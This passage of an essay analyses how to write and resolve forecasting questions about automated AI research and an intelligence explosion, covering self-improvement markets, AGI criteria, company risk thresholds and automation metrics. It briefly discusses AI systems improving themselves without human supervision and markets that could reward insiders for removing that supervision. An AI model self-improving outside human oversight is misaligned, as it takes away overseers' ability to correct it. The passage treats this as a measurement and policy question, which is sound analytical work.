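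In a spurious resolution, an event meets the written criteria but misses their purpose. In the guide's example, a question about whether a government will nationalize an AI lab would resolve yes if the US took over Ford, which has a self-driving research division, for reasons related to car manufacturing. A real case is a Metaculus question about when an AI could build a programming system that can itself write a speech-transcription system from scratch. Some users argue that this has already happened, since a modern coding model can download standard datasets and write a short, conventional training script. The question's background text is about AI systems that design better versions of themselves, but the criteria don't require the new system to be an improvement.

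A trivial pathway is a cause that decides a question's answer but has little to do with the question's purpose. The guide describes a question about superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds, where the answer depended mostly on whether anyone competent would bother to try. Similarly, the answer to "Will an AI company announce before 2029 that AI does all its research?" depends heavily on the company's lawyers and marketing staff. Suppose a given company has a 20% chance of reaching that point, a 60% chance of announcing it if it does, and a 10% chance of claiming it if it doesn't. An announcement would then raise the probability that AI does all the company's research from 20% to only 60%, and silence would lower it to 10%.

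A badly set threshold can make the answer obvious or let an unimportant detail decide it. "Will AI do 100% of the work in AI research?" could resolve no for decades just because a person has to sign the electricity contract. With a 95% threshold, the answer would depend on how much of the research AI does. A numeric question doesn't need a threshold, but its writer still has to choose the range of possible answers. Metaculus recommends a range just wide enough that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside it.

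A question creates bad incentives when the forecast that earns the best score differs from what the forecaster believes. Nobody will collect points for correctly predicting that the world ends in 2029, so the best strategy is to give the lowest probability the site allows. Incentives can also affect the event itself. Metaculus discourages questions that would reward someone for causing harm if the stakes were high enough. A large real-money market on whether an AI company will let its systems improve themselves without supervision would pay insiders to remove the supervision.

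### A market on three self-improvement cycles

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* is a serious attempt to turn recursive self-improvement into a resolvable question. A single AI system has to find a way to change its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (the software that runs the finished model), make the change, and gain at least 5% on a "standardized benchmark". It must do this three times in a row with no human intervention between cycles. Choosing from a human-written list of improvements doesn't count, and someone has to verify the result independently. These rules exclude many weak claims but leave several important issues unresolved.

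If a question requires a 5% improvement per cycle, its criteria need to specify what the 5% is a percentage of. For a system that starts at 90% on a benchmark, three gains of five percentage points would lead to a score of 105%, and three relative gains of 5% would lead to about 104%, both of which are impossible. If 5% means 5% fewer errors, three cycles would raise the score to only about 91.4%.

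The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and the system succeeds on 60% of them. If separate runs are independent, an unchanged system will score at least five points higher on its second run about 15% of the time. With ten such benchmarks to choose from in each cycle, it would appear to improve three times in a row about half the time. The rules don't limit computing power either, so a system could change its inference pipeline to try each task a hundred times and submit the best answer.

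They also set no minimum size for the system, so a toy could qualify. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has built a setup in which an AI agent edits a single file of training code and tests each change by training a miniature model for five minutes. Large gains are easier to find in a small, poorly optimized model than in a leading one. If three of the agent's edits each gained 5%, some traders would expect the question to resolve yes. Others would point out that the agent isn't editing itself, or that Karpathy's written instructions amount to a list of improvements.

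"No human intervention" is the hardest condition to check. Restarting a crashed server could count as intervention. Because the condition only applies between cycles, a researcher might be allowed to step in during one. Proving that nobody intervened would take complete logs from the company, and the market has no rule for who would examine them.

Even a clear yes wouldn't show that progress was accelerating. If the first cycle took a week, the second a month and the third a year, the system would pass although its progress was slowing sharply.

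The prices aren't very informative either. At one point before October 2026, the market gave a 26% chance of the event happening before October 2027. Future Shock, the site that proposed the question, had predicted July 2027, give or take six months. But only two people had traded, and the prices implied no chance of it happening between December 2029 and December 2030.

### Redrafting it

Five repairs fix most of this, and each one gives up part of the original meaning.

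1. An outside evaluator chooses a test of at least 1,000 unpublished tasks before the run starts, and each cycle has to add five percentage points on that test. The starting model must succeed on 30% to 60% of the tasks, which leaves room for three gains. An unchanged system would then pass a cycle by luck only about 1% of the time. What this loses is any improvement the test doesn't measure, such as better judgment about which research is worth doing.
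2. No cycle may use more training compute than the one before, and no later model may use more compute per task than the starting model. This stops a company from buying the gain. But in a real intelligence explosion AI might also help companies get more chips, and this version ignores that.
3. The starting model must be within 10 points of the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That excludes toys, along with small experiments that could have been the earliest warning.
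4. The criteria list what people may do. They may repair hardware, and pause or stop the run for safety, but they can't edit code, data or prompts, or choose between the system's proposals. "No human intervention" becomes "no human research decisions", which is weaker. It is also safer to reward.
5. The evaluator must have access to the full logs and publish its findings before the deadline. If no report appears, the question resolves no. This makes it easy to settle, but a company that runs the loop in secret now produces a no.

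The redrafted question reads:

> Before January 1, 2030 (UTC), will METR, the UK AI Security Institute or a successor to either publish a report confirming that an AI system completed three consecutive improvement cycles on a language model? On the day the run begins, the starting model must score no more than 10 points below the highest-scoring public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the evaluator decides whether the starting model is comparable to the best public models. In each cycle, the system must choose and carry out a change to the model's training, architecture or inference code, and the new model's success rate must be at least 5 percentage points higher than the previous model's. The evaluator measures success rates on at least 1,000 unpublished tasks, fixed before the run, of which the starting model completes 30% to 60%. No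 cycle may use more training compute than the previous one, and no model may use more compute per task than the starting model. From the start of the first cycle to the end of the third, people may repair hardware and may pause or stop the run for safety, but they may not edit code, data or prompts, or select among proposed changes. The evaluator must have had access to the complete logs. If no report confirms all of this before the deadline, the question resolves No. If the named evaluators publish conflicting findings about the same run, it resolves Ambiguous.

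An administrator could settle this by reading one report, probably within Metaculus' 15-minute limit. But the fifth repair makes the probability harder to interpret. A forecast of 12% could mean that the event is unlikely, or that it is likely but outsiders will rarely get to check. It helps to add a companion question on whether either evaluator will publish a report on any such attempt, successful or not. If forecasters give that 40%, 12% for the main question implies a 30% success rate among reported attempts. That rate could still differ from the success rate of all attempts, because companies might only invite evaluators when they expect to pass.

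A second companion question could have forecasters estimate the length of the third cycle divided by the length of the first. This would partly address the original question of whether progress is accelerating, though a ratio somewhat above 1 wouldn't rule out acceleration, because five points may be harder to gain at 65% than at 40%.

### When a precise list of tests drifts from its concept

Precise criteria can also become less relevant as AI changes. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for the date when a single system would pass four tests. The first is a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human in conversation, and the system must do well enough to win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize contest. It must also score at least 90% on Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), reach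 the 75th percentile on the SAT's math section, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

In 2020 it was reasonable to think that only a fairly general system could do all four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest because it was the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), by February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single system. It is also unclear who would certify the Turing test. The Loebner contest has lapsed, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for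 an AI* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous, so the administrators would have to decide which other test is close enough.

The date when Metaculus's "weak AGI" question resolves now depends partly on whether anyone tests a current model on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, under the required conditions, which is a trivial pathway. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of 2025, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule. By the end of October 2025, the median had moved two years later, to October 17, 2027, even though AI had improved quickly in the meantime.

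A second Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", has harder tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the criteria as they stood in March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, average at least 90% accuracy on a large set of exam-style questions, and pass a programming test. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions.

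Both questions were still open in mid-2026, according to Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | not available | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

The median for general AI moved forward by more than two and a half years, while the median for weakly general AI moved by six weeks. The easier question had less room to move, but we would also expect a small shift if its date now depends more on the leftover tests than on AI capabilities.

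Forecasters disagree about whether these lists measure generality. Critics say a company could train one model on exactly these tasks, and that a model that passed them might be poor at everything else. Defenders answer that a single system able to do such different tasks could almost certainly do many others, and that no company has tried to train for the list alone. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* priced yes at 76%, but had only seven traders. It will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

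The defenders have the better argument about generality, but it doesn't help with an intelligence explosion. None of the tests involves AI research.

The "general AI" question requires a system to build a Ferrari using a robot arm. An AI system could take over all the research at a leading company before anyone tested it on that task, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way while the question is still open.

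The drift also affects any question that measures time from that resolution. The median Metaculus forecast for the time between "weak AGI" and superintelligence is 28.1 months. If the Atari game requirement delays the first date by a year, that gap shrinks by a year even though AI has not progressed any faster.

### Who settles the question

Public datasets leave the least room for argument about how a question resolves. One Manifold market about AI in 2026 uses Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizon estimates, and links to each. Anyone can check the answer, and the people who produce the data usually have no stake in the question. But the dataset may measure something only loosely related to the claim, and its publisher may change the method or stop updating it. For example, if Epoch AI recalculated old scores after adding new benchmarks, a model could cross a threshold without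 having changed. The criteria should therefore specify which version of the data counts and on what date.

A company's own report draws on much better evidence, but the company chooses what to publish and how to define the terms. It has reason to exaggerate how much research its AI does when it is raising money, and to understate it when it fears regulation. The same problems affect questions that resolve when a company declares that a model has crossed one of its own risk thresholds. Some facts are never made public. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a market on a well-known intelligence explosion scenario, excludes questions such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research, because nobody could resolve them accurately.

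An expert panel can settle questions that no dataset covers. Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, made up of volunteer AI researchers, to do this. Such a panel can judge whether AI could do something that nobody has tried. Suppose someone in 2000 had predicted that by 2020 an AI could learn superhuman Othello only by playing itself. The methods existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the program, the prediction would count as wrong under a literal reading. The council could instead judge whether a competent team would have been at least 95% likely to succeed. This approach would also work for the Atari test.

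The drawback of a panel is that forecasters have to predict its opinion as well as the event. *AI safety forecasting questions* assigns many of its questions to a similar council, but concedes that on some of them the council would know no more than the forecasters. The panel also has to exist when the question resolves, perhaps ten years later. The criteria should name its members or explain how to choose them, and state how many votes are needed for a decision. Manifold's market on weak AGI in 2025 relied on agreement among unnamed "industry experts", and one trader who wanted to bet rejected that criterion because they considered such experts biased.

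On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually resolves it, and can follow the question's purpose when the wording fails. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* takes this approach. Its creator focuses on AI that could replace a remote worker, and asked people not to trade until they had helped clarify the definition. Asking for objections before forecasting begins is good practice whoever resolves the question. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open, because they can alter what earlier forecasters were predicting.

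When a question's author also resolves it, traders are partly betting on one person's judgment, so the default rule for unclear cases matters a lot. A Manifold market on a software-driven intelligence explosion before 2040 resolves no if it isn't clear that AI-automated research was a major cause of rapid progress. Since growth in computing power will probably contribute too, the cause could easily be unclear. Someone who gives the explosion a 40% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of being clearly attributable to AI-automated research if it does, should forecast 20%.

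AI systems are the newest kind of resolver. In Manifold's *AI singularity props*, an AI searches the web, adds new options, clarifies the criteria and resolves the results. People also use AI to score their own forecasts. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who delegated much of the scoring of ten personal predictions to two models, Fable and Sol.

### How accurate AI question writers and resolvers are

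The best evidence on this comes from Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, search the web, and draft questions that would resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Other agents then rated each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three passed, and removing duplicates left 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts.

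Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found that three should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate, so the advantage isn't certain.

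The AI resolvers got four of the 100 questions wrong, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%). One error was a false yes, one was a false no, and two were answers to questions they should have annulled. They annulled only one of the three questions that needed it. Across the full set they annulled five questions, although an annulment rate of 3.9% would imply about 58. Gemini 3 Pro alone would have annulled none, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources.

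That bias would do more damage on questions about an intelligence explosion, where missing evidence is the usual problem. The agents also struggled to establish that something had *not* happened when the event wouldn't have made the news, and "no person intervened" is that kind of claim. None of the twelve topics in the set was AI research, and every question resolved within about three months. Newer models may well do better, but we can't infer from the published error rates how they would perform on questions that take years to resolve and depend on company secrets.

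Even a small error rate matters when the event is rare. If 2% of questions should resolve yes, and a resolver wrongly marks 1.5% of the rest as yes, about four in ten of its yes resolutions will be wrong. AI could reasonably handle the routine cases, but a person should have to confirm any yes or disputed result.

### Questions that may never resolve

Some of the most important questions have no observable answer, such as how fast AI progress would have been in 2028 if AI systems hadn't helped with the research. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets can't handle such questions, because they need an observable event to decide who gets paid.

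In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2021, two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each person's score depends on how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look carefully for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. In a test on questions that could be resolved, this method worked about as well as scoring people on the outcomes.

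The weakness is that it rewards agreement, whether or not the group is right. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons for a probability of 30% but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.0625 for reporting 30% and none for reporting 5%. So the method discourages people from using evidence or arguments that the others don't have, and these may matter most when the event is unprecedented.

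The result also depends on who is in the groups. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A forecast of 3% would score well against the experts and badly against the superforecasters. AI forecasters don't solve this problem. Alexander reports that they now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but two groups of copies of one model would agree because they had the same training.

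Another approach is to test forecasters in a world that can be replayed. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can then score forecasts about cause and effect. But forecasters who do well at this may not do well at judging AI's contribution to research, because the game's rules stay fixed.

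### Bets paid in advance

An ordinary bet fails if winning it is worthless. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone couldn't collect if they were right, and someone who expects it to make everyone rich may not care about the money. This problem stopped Christiano and Yudkowsky from betting on fast growth.

A bet on whether AI will end the world can work if the pessimist is paid first, because a pessimist who turns out to be right can't collect afterward. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to give Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

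The terms look like even odds, but they also work like a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. The probability at which Yudkowsky breaks even therefore depends on the rates at which he could otherwise invest or borrow.

| Yearly return above inflation | Chance of the world ending at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card should accept these terms even if they are sure the world will survive. Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will be able and willing to pay in 2030. Larger stakes would need collateral, which would defeat the purpose if it tied up the money the pessimist wants to spend.

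This bet hardly needs a resolver, because Caplan has almost certainly won if anyone is alive to dispute the result. A prepaid bet on an intelligence explosion that people survive would need one, and both sides would have to agree on the criteria before either pays.

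## Questions about the automation of AI research

Research automation is an early step in the argument for an intelligence explosion, so questions about it should resolve sooner than most. But "AI automates AI research" has no agreed meaning. Writers have variously defined it as a choice between people and AI, a risk level a company declares, a goal a company sets itself, or a measured quantity.

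### Firing the engineers or giving up the AI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines its main milestones by hypothetical choices an AI company would make. An Automated Coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

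AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives more exact versions of both. AI 2027 used an older milestone, the "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined in *Timelines Forecast*.

| Milestone | What the AI has to match | Limits on cost and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The company's best engineer, on any coding task in AI research | 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of its compute |
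| Automated Coder | All the company's coders together, working without AI | 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A staff of researchers who all have the research taste of the best one | 1% of its compute, and it must also qualify as an Automated Coder |

Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

The two coding milestones require very different amounts of labor. At a company with 1,000 research engineers, an Automated Coder has to do the work of 1,000 people. A superhuman coder has to supply 30,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, which is the raw labor of 900,000 top engineers. Lifland guessed in 2025 that getting from human cost and speed to that level would take about seven months at the 2024 rate of progress, with an 80% range of one month to four years.

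Comparisons of forecasts over time have to allow for changes in the event being forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In August 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The dates are about the same, but an Automated Coder is an easier milestone to reach, so Lifland's expectations had probably moved a little later.

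These definitions have a company choose between its engineers and its AI, but a real company can keep both. Suppose the engineers alone would produce 100 units of work, the AI alone 100, and the two together 1,000. The AI would qualify as an Automated Coder, but the company would lose 90% of its output if it fired the engineers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could rise. A question that resolved on layoffs would probably miss the milestone, and it could resolve yes because a company had run out of money.

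The exact versions also concern an AI hypothetically placed in the "present day", which meant December 2025. By 2028 nobody will be able to recreate a company as it was then, and its engineers may have forgotten how to work without AI.

### Observable substitutes for the staffing choice

The AI Futures Project has tried using METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift as proxies for the Automated Coder. The oldest is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It is hard to decide which time horizon is long enough. In 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. The ends of that range are almost 14 doublings apart, or about five years of progress at the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model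 predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the AI Futures Model, where a single parameter for how the time horizon grows could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They take an uplift of 20 to correspond to an Automated Coder, although their full model gives 32. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder. Using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

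So the threshold is much less of a problem than it was with time horizons, but the starting point is a bigger one. The same calculation gives about May 2029 if uplift in August 2026 was really 1.2, and September 2027 if it was 4. Most published uplift figures are staff members' own estimates, and a question that relied on them could easily resolve too early.

An experiment would come closer to the original choice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. The people and the AI represent the two sides of the staffing choice, and the mixed teams show what a company would lose by firing anyone. A question could read:

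> Before January 1, 2029 (UTC), will METR, the UK AI Security Institute or a successor to either publish a randomized comparison, run at an AI company, in which AI systems working alone completed at least as many coding tasks as the company's engineers did without AI? The comparison must use at least 100 tasks from the company's own backlog, each of which its engineers expected to take a week or more. Both groups must have the same deadlines, and the AI systems may not cost more per task than the engineers. Reviewers who don't know who did the work must judge each result. The question resolves No if no such comparison is published in time.

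This would take about two years of engineering time, which a large company could afford. It would still favor the AI somewhat, since the engineers would be out of practice. It also leaves out work that doesn't divide into week-long pieces, such as maintaining a huge codebase for years.

Research taste is harder to test. A company could ask its best researchers and an AI system to predict the results of the same proposed experiments, then run a random sample of them and see whose predictions were right more often. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. But a Superhuman AI Researcher needs to come up with good ideas as well as pick the better of two.

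### Risk levels that companies declare

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

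Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, also has two levels for machine learning research. One covers AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The other covers AI that can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and AI could meet the first condition years before the second.

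Questions about these levels are easy to settle. For example, "Will OpenAI rate a model High for AI self-improvement before 2028?" can be settled using only the system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. The first card under version 2 reported that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category. The contents of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 17, list tests for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but only tests for High in self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, its top level, for cybersecurity, so the company is willing to use that level.

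The rating could still be a poor guide to what the model can do. Under the framework, OpenAI can't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI would face these restrictions, and it also decides whether a model has reached either level. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. The essay also compares OpenAI's fivefold speed-up with a twofold threshold at Anthropic, and objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or "several months".

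The second Critical condition would also give a late warning. If "several months" means four, a company that meets it has already made progress that would have taken 20 months at the 2024 pace. A question about the High threshold would give an earlier warning.

The essay proposes a different red line, at which companies would halt once the 50% time horizon measured by METR passed two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Independent evaluation removes the conflict of interest, but the result would depend heavily on which tasks the evaluator used. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models already had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He put this at about 20 times the horizon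 on METR's tasks. The same models might therefore have passed the line on the tasks Greenblatt described while remaining far below it on METR's.

Question writers also have to plan for the company rewriting its framework. Version 1 of OpenAI's framework tracked "model autonomy", and version 2 dropped that category. Writers of long-running questions should specify what happens if the level disappears, and whether a model counts if the company treats it as High only as a precaution. If the level disappears, I would not rely on a successor level that the company picks, since it could be easier or harder to reach.

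### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set two public goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called both dates "plausible", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research.

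On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement cites no outside evaluation of the claim.

The claim is probably true under that definition, because the definition is easy to meet. It sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finishes one in ten three-day tasks might qualify. It also doesn't limit how much people can direct the system. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Someone who had pictured an intern working alone for three days and returning with results could reasonably have answered no.

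Greenblatt's experience suggests that the goal wasn't very demanding either. By about March 2026, Greenblatt had used public models from Anthropic, with some custom software, to complete pieces of straightforward safety research that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks. The models often showed poor judgment, and Greenblatt compensated by having them do extra work. If such a system counts as an intern, it existed six months before OpenAI's deadline, and forecasters learned very little from the September announcement.

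Pachocki's condition about accelerating research is harder to settle. OpenAI reports more code and more experiments per researcher, but it also had much more compute than in 2025, and it warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures. Its evidence that research as a whole is faster comes largely from its own staff's impressions.

The press coverage could also lead to a wrong answer. OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Kahn described this as more than three days of "research output" per human day. But an agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a full workday to OpenAI's figure without producing any output. If a question asked whether AI does most of OpenAI's research and accepted credible media reports as evidence, someone could use Kahn's sentence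 to argue that AI does 76% of it (3.1 ÷ 4.1).

OpenAI's 2028 goal needs a fixed definition soon, because descriptions of it already differ. The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher that runs independent projects, while OpenAI now describes one that "can work under human supervision". A better question is whether an outside evaluator will report that an OpenAI system completed at least 10 of 20 preselected projects with no human input between the brief and the final write-up. Each project would be a month's work for a skilled researcher.

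### Measuring automation directly

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Several would make good forecasting questions if companies published them, but each can also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

The capital share is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research. It should rise as AI systems, which run on compute, replace people. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers, for a capital share of 67%. If AI lets it halve its research staff, the share rises to 80%. But the share would also reach 80% if the company kept everyone and doubled its compute spending to train bigger models. A bidding war for star researchers would lower the share, however much work AI was doing.

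A second metric, the distribution of compute, helps tell these cases apart. Automation should shift compute toward running AI systems inside the company, while a bigger training run shifts it toward training. A question could require both numbers to pass a threshold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think outsiders could roughly estimate the distribution of compute from public sources.

Tracking how researchers spend their time would measure the work more directly. Software on their computers would sort what they do into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI systems and reviewing their output. A large shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing it would be strong evidence of automation. The shift might later reverse if AI systems became good enough that nobody reviewed their output. A question should therefore resolve positively if the share of time spent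 directing and reviewing passes a threshold in any quarter before the closing date, even if it later falls. The software would also face objections from employees who don't want their employer watching their screens.

Headcount is the easiest of these to observe, since outsiders can count researchers on LinkedIn, but it is probably the slowest to reflect automation. CSET notes that AI could sideline employees before a company changes its hiring and firing.

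Most of the better data would come from companies that have reasons to keep it private. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. This would help governments, but a total can hide the company that matters most. If one of five equally large companies had automated 90% of its research and the others 30%, the published average would be 42%.

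### Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 26%

In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. Greenblatt's forecasts for the same deadline, mostly formed in February and March, were lower. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of what Redwood Research calls AI R&D parity, where the leading company would lose less by firing everyone who works on AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation, where firing them all would slow progress by only about 5%, at perhaps 26%.

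Taken literally, Clark's event is harder to reach than Greenblatt's full automation. If a company's research involves no people, firing its human staff wouldn't slow the research, so full automation in Greenblatt's sense must also have happened. Anyone who gives 60% to Clark's event should therefore give at least 60% to Greenblatt's. On this reading, the different definitions can't explain any of the gap of 34 percentage points, and all of it comes from disagreement about AI.

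But Clark's phrase could be read more loosely, for example as a single project done without people. That could happen while people still do much of the important work. Greenblatt might well give that a 60% chance, and then the two forecasts would be compatible.

Timing may explain some of the gap. Greenblatt's probability for full automation had recently almost doubled from around 15%, largely because new models were better than expected, so two more months of news could have changed it again. Greenblatt also mostly ignored the chance that governments would act aggressively to slow AI down. If Clark's 60% allows for that, the disagreement is larger than it looks.

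Most of the gap is probably real, because the literal reading is the natural one and Greenblatt's forecasts under his own two definitions are only four points apart. Having both forecasters forecast both events would test this. Forecasts are much easier to compare when they share a milestone. For example, Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra have both forecast roughly the same version of parity, with medians of early 2031 and early 2030 respectively, so the one-year difference is mainly a disagreement about AI.

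### Why the same evidence convinces both sides

Better definitions won't settle every disagreement. In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on research automation with researchers from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, and CSET describes four of these pictures.

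| Picture | What AI takes over | Pace of progress | What human researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Eventually everything | Keeps accelerating | Almost nothing |
| Fizzle | A growing share | Levels off fairly early | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Only certain kinds of task | Held back by the remaining tasks | The tasks AI can't do |
| Expanding pie | Many of today's tasks | Possibly very fast | New tasks that AI can't do yet |

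All four predict that AI will take over more research tasks, so questions about the share of code that AI writes or about agent running time do little to distinguish them.

Each group can also fit awkward evidence to its view. When AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected a plateau took it as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software tools and predicted that performance would soon improve. OpenAI's figures from August 2026 can also be interpreted either way. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced, which could mean that planning is the next task to be automated or that automation will stop there.

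CSET arranges research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. It warns that data about the top of the ladder may not appear until shortly before full automation. The time AI takes to move from one rung to the next should be visible earlier, so a forecaster could ask how much time will pass between AI systems matching engineers at conducting experiments and matching researchers at having ideas.

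Another useful question is what share of researchers' working hours at a leading company will go to new tasks in 2028. To resolve it, an evaluator could publish a list of everything the company's researchers do in 2026, then measure the share of their hours in 2028 spent on tasks that aren't on it. The share would be large under the expanding pie and small under Amdahl's law, with people crowded into a few old tasks. In an explosion or a fizzle, people would work fewer hours in total, and only the pace of progress would distinguish the two.

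## Questions about acceleration and takeoff speed

Research automation leads to an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up progress. A question about speed needs a quantity and two dates to measure it between. Forecasters have measured the world economy, the time between two AI milestones, and the rate at which AI improves.

### Whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one

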